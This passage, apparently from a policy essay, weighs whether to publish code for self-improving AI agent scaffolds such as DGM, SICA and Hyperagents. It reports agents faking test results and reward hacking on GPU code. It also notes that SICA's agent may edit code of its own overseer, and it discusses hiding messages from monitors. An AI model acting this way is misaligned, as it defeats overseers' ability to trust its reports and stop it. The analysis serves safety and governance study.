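A longer test, in which the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, had a less striking result. Programs that started from an evolved hyperagent reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting from an evolved hyperagent seems to speed up early progress, but it doesn't clearly lead to a better final result. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

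| Premise | Do current scaffold-only systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Improvements compound | Partly: improvers can get better, but no experiment shows gains that keep growing |
| Nobody can reverse a release | Yes, as with other published code |
| Harm may fall on people who did not consent | Yes in principle, though the recorded accidents stayed inside laboratories |
| Warning time is short | Only weakly: searches take days or weeks, and the fixed model limits the gains |

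The answer on warning time could change even if no one publishes new agent code. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues write that the system stays within safe research boundaries because of sandboxing and "the current limitations of frontier" models. The second reason weakens each time a company releases a better model that the published code can call.

### The argument against, and the replies

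Opponents of stricter rules say that a release such as the DGM adds little, because comparable coding agents were already public. Supporters can reply that small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases made some form of misuse 5% easier than it was before, that misuse would end up 63% easier, although no single release looked important. This is a fair criticism of judging each release alone, but it applies equally to ordinary coding agents, which have improved faster and face no review.

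Opponents add that others soon rediscover the methods. AlphaEvolve's method, for example, had a well-supported public version within about four months. Supporters answer that four months is useful if someone uses the time to prepare defences. A rule that only postponed releases would therefore be hard to justify.

Secrecy also concentrates power. If academics had to keep their best search methods private, the companies with the most computing power would still develop their own and would face less competition. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which favours some restrictions, accepts this point. Atkinson doubts that openness solves the problem and argues that open-source generative AI hasn't broken up the existing oligopoly. Both claims are plausible for scaffolds, because open code lets a university group study self-improvement but doesn't give it the computing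 power of a large company.

Secrecy can hide good results as well as failures. Srikanth and colleagues found that their final AIDE² agent cheated less often than the starting agent, although many people would expect an agent that evolves to raise its score to become better at cheating. They tested the agents on a task outside the search, writing faster code for graphics processors, and counted a case as reward hacking when the code did well in an isolated speed test but the gain did not carry over to real training runs. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the agent that Weco's engineers had built. The final agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed, when it could have exploited the fault. The sample was only 38 cases per agent, and nobody knows which code changes caused the improvement.

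A supporter of stricter rules could ask developers to publish their findings about an agent's failures but withhold its code. Readers would then learn about the failures the developers had looked for, but would be less likely to hear about failures like those a student and two academics found when they ran the AI Scientist on a topic of their own.

The most practical objection is that no clear line separates this research from related work. AutoML, an established field that uses programs to search for better model designs and training settings, could count as AI improving AI. So could programmers' use of coding agents to write the next versions of those agents. Claude reportedly writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to a survey by Chen and colleagues.

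Lawmakers regulate activities that are hard to define, usually by listing specific features. For example, the US policy on high-risk biology lists seven effects that bring a project under review. An unclear boundary is therefore a reason to choose carefully what triggers a rule, and it makes only the vaguest rules unworkable.

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom considers the question more generally in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because each has different effects. He expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, since more people can use and improve the technology.

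Bostrom's main worry is about the period when someone is close to building very advanced AI. If the leading developer is a year ahead of its rivals, it can spend six months on safety and still finish first. If everyone shares code and scientific results, the lead may shrink to a month. A careful developer may then skip any safety measure that takes longer than that, or lose to someone who does. Openness about safety techniques and goals doesn't have this drawback, and he considers it plausibly good in both the short and the long term.

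He also sees a benefit in a closer race, which makes it less likely that one company or government will control the technology alone. Openness also lets outsiders work on safety problems. Whether openness is better overall may depend on whose interests count. People alive today gain from faster progress, for example through better medicine, while someone who gives equal weight to all future generations has more reason to accept a delay that lowers the risk of disaster.

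This argument supports treating the parts of a release of agent code differently. Publishing the DGM's logs of faked tests is openness about safety and doesn't help anyone win a race, while publishing its search code is openness about source code and science. However, Bostrom's worry applies only if the code narrows the gap between leading developers, and the DGM's best agent was no better than public tools they could already download. The worry would apply to a method that made AI research itself much cheaper, because the developers with the most computing power could use it at once.

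### Shevlane and Dafoe on attackers and defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, two researchers in AI governance, ask when publication does more to prevent misuse than to assist it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), they compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. The answer depends on

- whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway;
- how well each side can understand and apply it;
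- whether an effective defence exists, and whether anyone has the resources to find it;
- how easily that defence can spread to everyone who needs it.

Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can write one patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking that the same conditions hold for AI. If an AI system helps someone deceive people, for example, no company can fix people's vulnerability to deception with a patch.

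The answer depends on the risk. Publication seems justified for Roesner and Kohno's work on planted flaws, because attackers could have thought of poisoning a benchmark themselves and developers can respond with little effort, for instance by keeping the prompt wording that protected the original DGM. The balance of benefit and harm is less certain for malware. Software companies can use the same agent to find their own weaknesses, but they then have to repair many separate programs, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired program.

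The framework is poorly suited to the risk that published code will speed up AI research. A company that uses the code to speed up its own work isn't an attacker, and no defender can patch the result. Bostrom's argument about races is the better guide to that risk.

### A simple model of delay

A short calculation can combine rediscovery with the balance of harm and benefit. Suppose that withholding the code delays everyone else by $T$ months. In each of those months, the world avoids harm $h$ and loses benefit $b$. The value of withholding is

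$$V = T\,(h-b)$$

The speed of rediscovery sets $T$, which can make the value larger or smaller. It can't turn a good decision into a bad one unless withholding also has a fixed cost, such as running a review. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

In the first example, an agent that tests software for weaknesses would do 5 units of harm and 2 units of good a month, so withholding it is worth 3 units a month. If other groups need 12 months to build the same thing, withholding it is worth 36 units, or 21 after subtracting 15 for the review. If they need 4 months, it is worth 12 units, or −3 after the same subtraction.

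In the second example, software companies would also use the published agent to find and fix their own weaknesses, which would add 6 units of good a month.

| Invented case | $T$ | $h$ | $b$ | Value before review cost | Value after review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rediscovery | 12 | 5 | 2 | +36 | +21 |
| Fast rediscovery | 4 | 5 | 2 | +12 | −3 |
| Slow rediscovery, useful for defence | 12 | 5 | 8 | −36 | −51 |

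With a large defensive benefit, slow rediscovery makes withholding worse, because defenders go without the tool for longer.

In this model, the two sides also disagree most about the probability of a disaster. Suppose ordinary misuse does 1 unit of harm a month, withholding the code forgoes 3 units of benefit a month, and a disaster would do 100,000 units of harm. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in 10,000 a month adds 10 units to $h$, so withholding gains 8 units a month, while someone who puts it at one in a million adds only 0.1, so withholding loses 1.9. No experiment on current systems can tell these two probabilities apart, so people can accept the same evidence and still reach opposite conclusions about withholding.

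For the DGM, $T$ was close to zero, since SICA had appeared about a month earlier. Withholding the DGM's code would have achieved little regardless of $h$ and $b$, although its search rule performed better than SICA's.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats every month alike. If a much stronger model comes out in month six, a four-month delay covers only the months in which the code is least dangerous. The formula also leaves out lasting benefits from preparation, since a company that repairs its software during the delay is still safer after the release.

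### Who holds which view?

Many recent warnings are about whether anyone should do this research, which is a separate question from whether to publish it. A person who opposes starting a powerful self-improvement loop can still want academics to publish small experiments, and someone who supports the research could want companies to keep the code private.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, gives the first kind of warning in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He argues that people don't understand the risks well enough to call the process safe. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members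 were picturing different outcomes, from a stronger version of today's AI to one whose way of thinking humans couldn't follow. They also had trouble defining recursive self-improvement. If the term covers a process in which AI speeds up some steps and people do the rest, he writes, that "already seems true today".

He then models the decision as a game between two parties. Each gains 1 by starting the process, and each start does expected damage $r$ to both. If the damage from two starts adds up, starting changes a party's own result by $1-r$, so a selfish party starts whenever $r$ is below 1. If both start, each ends up with $1-2r$, which is negative when $r$ is above ½. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when $r$ is between ½ and 1, because two selfish parties will both start even though each would be better off if neither did.

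The game changes if one disaster is as bad as two. With $r$ at 1.5, both parties get 0 if neither starts. But a party that expects the other to start does better by starting too, because it suffers the damage either way. Conitzer compares this to neighbours who light candles in a shared house that may be extremely flammable. He thinks they should be able to agree not to light them.

Publishing working code would add players to Conitzer's game, though he doesn't discuss publication. If the damage adds up, each new player who starts makes things worse for everyone. If one disaster is as bad as two, an extra player adds no damage once somebody has started, but makes an agreement to hold back harder to reach, because more people have to keep it.

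Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also focuses on how companies do the research. He wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

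*Comprehension Audits* points out that rules that apply only to publicly deployed models don't cover research automation inside a company. A publication rule would have the same gap. A company that never publishes its self-improving system would avoid review, while a university group publishing a much weaker system would have to go through it. The paper also cites a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. The sample is small, and the ranking measures concern about the research, not support for limits on publishing it.

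The developers of the best-known systems support both doing and publishing the work. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues list methods for controlled, auditable self-improvement among the benefits of the research, but they discourage people from running the agents outside a sandbox or for security-sensitive work. Robeyns and colleagues see no significant direct harm to society from SICA. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, warning that such systems could eventually evolve faster than people can audit them and that today's safeguards may become infeasible. But they still published the code and complete experiment logs, partly so that others could audit the work.

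*Agentic Economies* argues most clearly for restricting access. It suggests that researchers should reach AI scientists doing sensitive work only through monitored online services, after identity checks and with detailed records of what they do. It cites biological danger as a case where openness may favour attackers, so its argument is weaker for an agent that edits Python files.

Defenders of open AI include the nonprofit Ai2 and the companies Hugging Face and Meta. According to Atkinson, a critic of their position who worked as a lawyer at Ai2 until January 2025, they argue that openness widens access and speeds up innovation, and that problems will shrink as more people can study open systems. Atkinson calls the last argument circular because it answers the harms of openness with more openness. But he accepts that open code helps researchers reproduce and examine results, and his proposed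 exception for non-commercial research reflects that.

| Source | On doing the research | On publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (DGM) | Continue, with safeguards | Benefits of release outweigh the risks |
| Robeyns and colleagues (SICA) | Continue, with close observation | Share the code |
| Zhang and colleagues (*Hyperagents*) | Continue, but safeguards may stop working | Release code and logs |
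| Conitzer | Don't start a powerful loop before people understand the risks | No position |
| Amodei | Slow down and coordinate | Not part of his proposal |
| *Agentic Economies* | Continue, under monitoring | Restrict access to sensitive work |
| Atkinson | No general objection | No special exemption for openness, except for genuine research |

### What could trigger a stricter rule?

A separate publication rule needs a trigger that developers can check before they publish. The rule could apply when a system updates model weights, can edit the process that improves it, has produced measured gains in research speed, or runs without human review.

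| Trigger | DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system updates model weights | No | No | No |
| The system can edit its improvement process | Partly: it edits the agent, but the diagnosis and archive rules are fixed | Mostly: it edits tools, prompts and oversight code, but not the formula for choosing the best agent | Yes, except for selection and evaluation in the main experiments |
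| Tests show faster research | No | No | Partly: it gets better at improving agents |
| No person approves each change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No person oversees the process | No | No | No |

**Weight updates.** Robeyns and colleagues give a technical reason for using weight updates as the trigger. People can supervise SICA by reading the model's written reasoning, and it would be hard for a model with fixed weights to hide messages in that text. If the weights also changed, they write, observation alone would be "clearly inadequate". But this trigger would miss all three systems and cover many routine training methods. Of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, Chen and colleagues placed 340 in the category of models that train on data or rewards they generate. A user could also add training to a scaffold after its release, and the DGM's developers envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts.

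**An editable improvement process.** This trigger comes closer to what makes recursive self-improvement distinctive, and it would cover Hyperagents but not the DGM. It would also alert reviewers that SICA's agent may edit the code of its own overseer, a model that by default checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can stop it. However, being able to edit the improvement process doesn't make that process better, so the trigger would also cover systems that achieve nothing.

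**Research speed.** A measured gain addresses the worry about compounding most directly. One could define the speed-up as

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{\text{cost for the old system to reach a given result}}{\text{cost for the new system to reach it}}$$

and require a review above, say, a factor of two. AIDE² shows how hard this would be to apply. In its inconclusive swap test, the evolved agent came near its final score after about 20 steps and the hand-built one after about 40, which looks like a factor of two but could be chance.

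Depending on the task, a speed-up on a benchmark could overstate or understate the effect on real research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended research on their own, even when they do well on tasks that a program can check. But it acknowledges that faster AI development may not require open-ended skills. Developers could also stay below the threshold by not running the test.

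A rule based on human review would cover all three systems if it applied whenever no person approves each change, but none of them if it applied only when nobody oversees the process at all. A more basic problem is that each user of the released code decides whether to provide human review.

These triggers work better in combination. A rule could require a review when a system can edit its own improvement process and a controlled test shows that it has become a better improver. Of the three systems, only Hyperagents would qualify. Conferences could stop developers from avoiding the test by rejecting any claim of recursive self-improvement made without it. This would also fill the gap that the October audit found in the evidence for better improvers.

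### How many papers would a rule cover?

Zihan Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of the workload. Their search for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" found 173 papers, 153 of them posted in 2026 and 106 of those between 1 September and 17 October. That is about 16 a week in those seven weeks, compared with between one and two a week from January to August.

Some of this growth probably comes from researchers applying a newly popular label to work they would once have called something else. But the work itself is growing too. When Chen and colleagues collected papers for their survey using broader search terms, they found fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Their searches favoured recent papers, so the actual rise may be less steep.

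If two experts each spent a day on every paper (an invented figure), reviewing the 16 papers a week that use the phrase would require more than six full-time reviewers. Much of that effort would be wasted, because 59 of the 173 papers did not meet the audit's criteria, including theory papers, surveys and a few that used the phrase for something unrelated.

A rule based on the phrase "recursive self-improvement" would also miss some of the most important work. Zihan Chen and colleagues checked 20 representative studies of self-improvement and found that their search had turned up only two of them. The phrase appears in the abstract of the Hyperagents paper but not in the abstracts of the DGM and SICA papers. If review depended on the wording, researchers could avoid it by changing a sentence.

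A rule covering papers that claim a better improver would be more manageable. Twenty-six of the studies in the audit made that claim, so if the proportions hold, the rule would cover two or three papers a week. A small board could review that many, though it would see only the systems that developers chose to publish.
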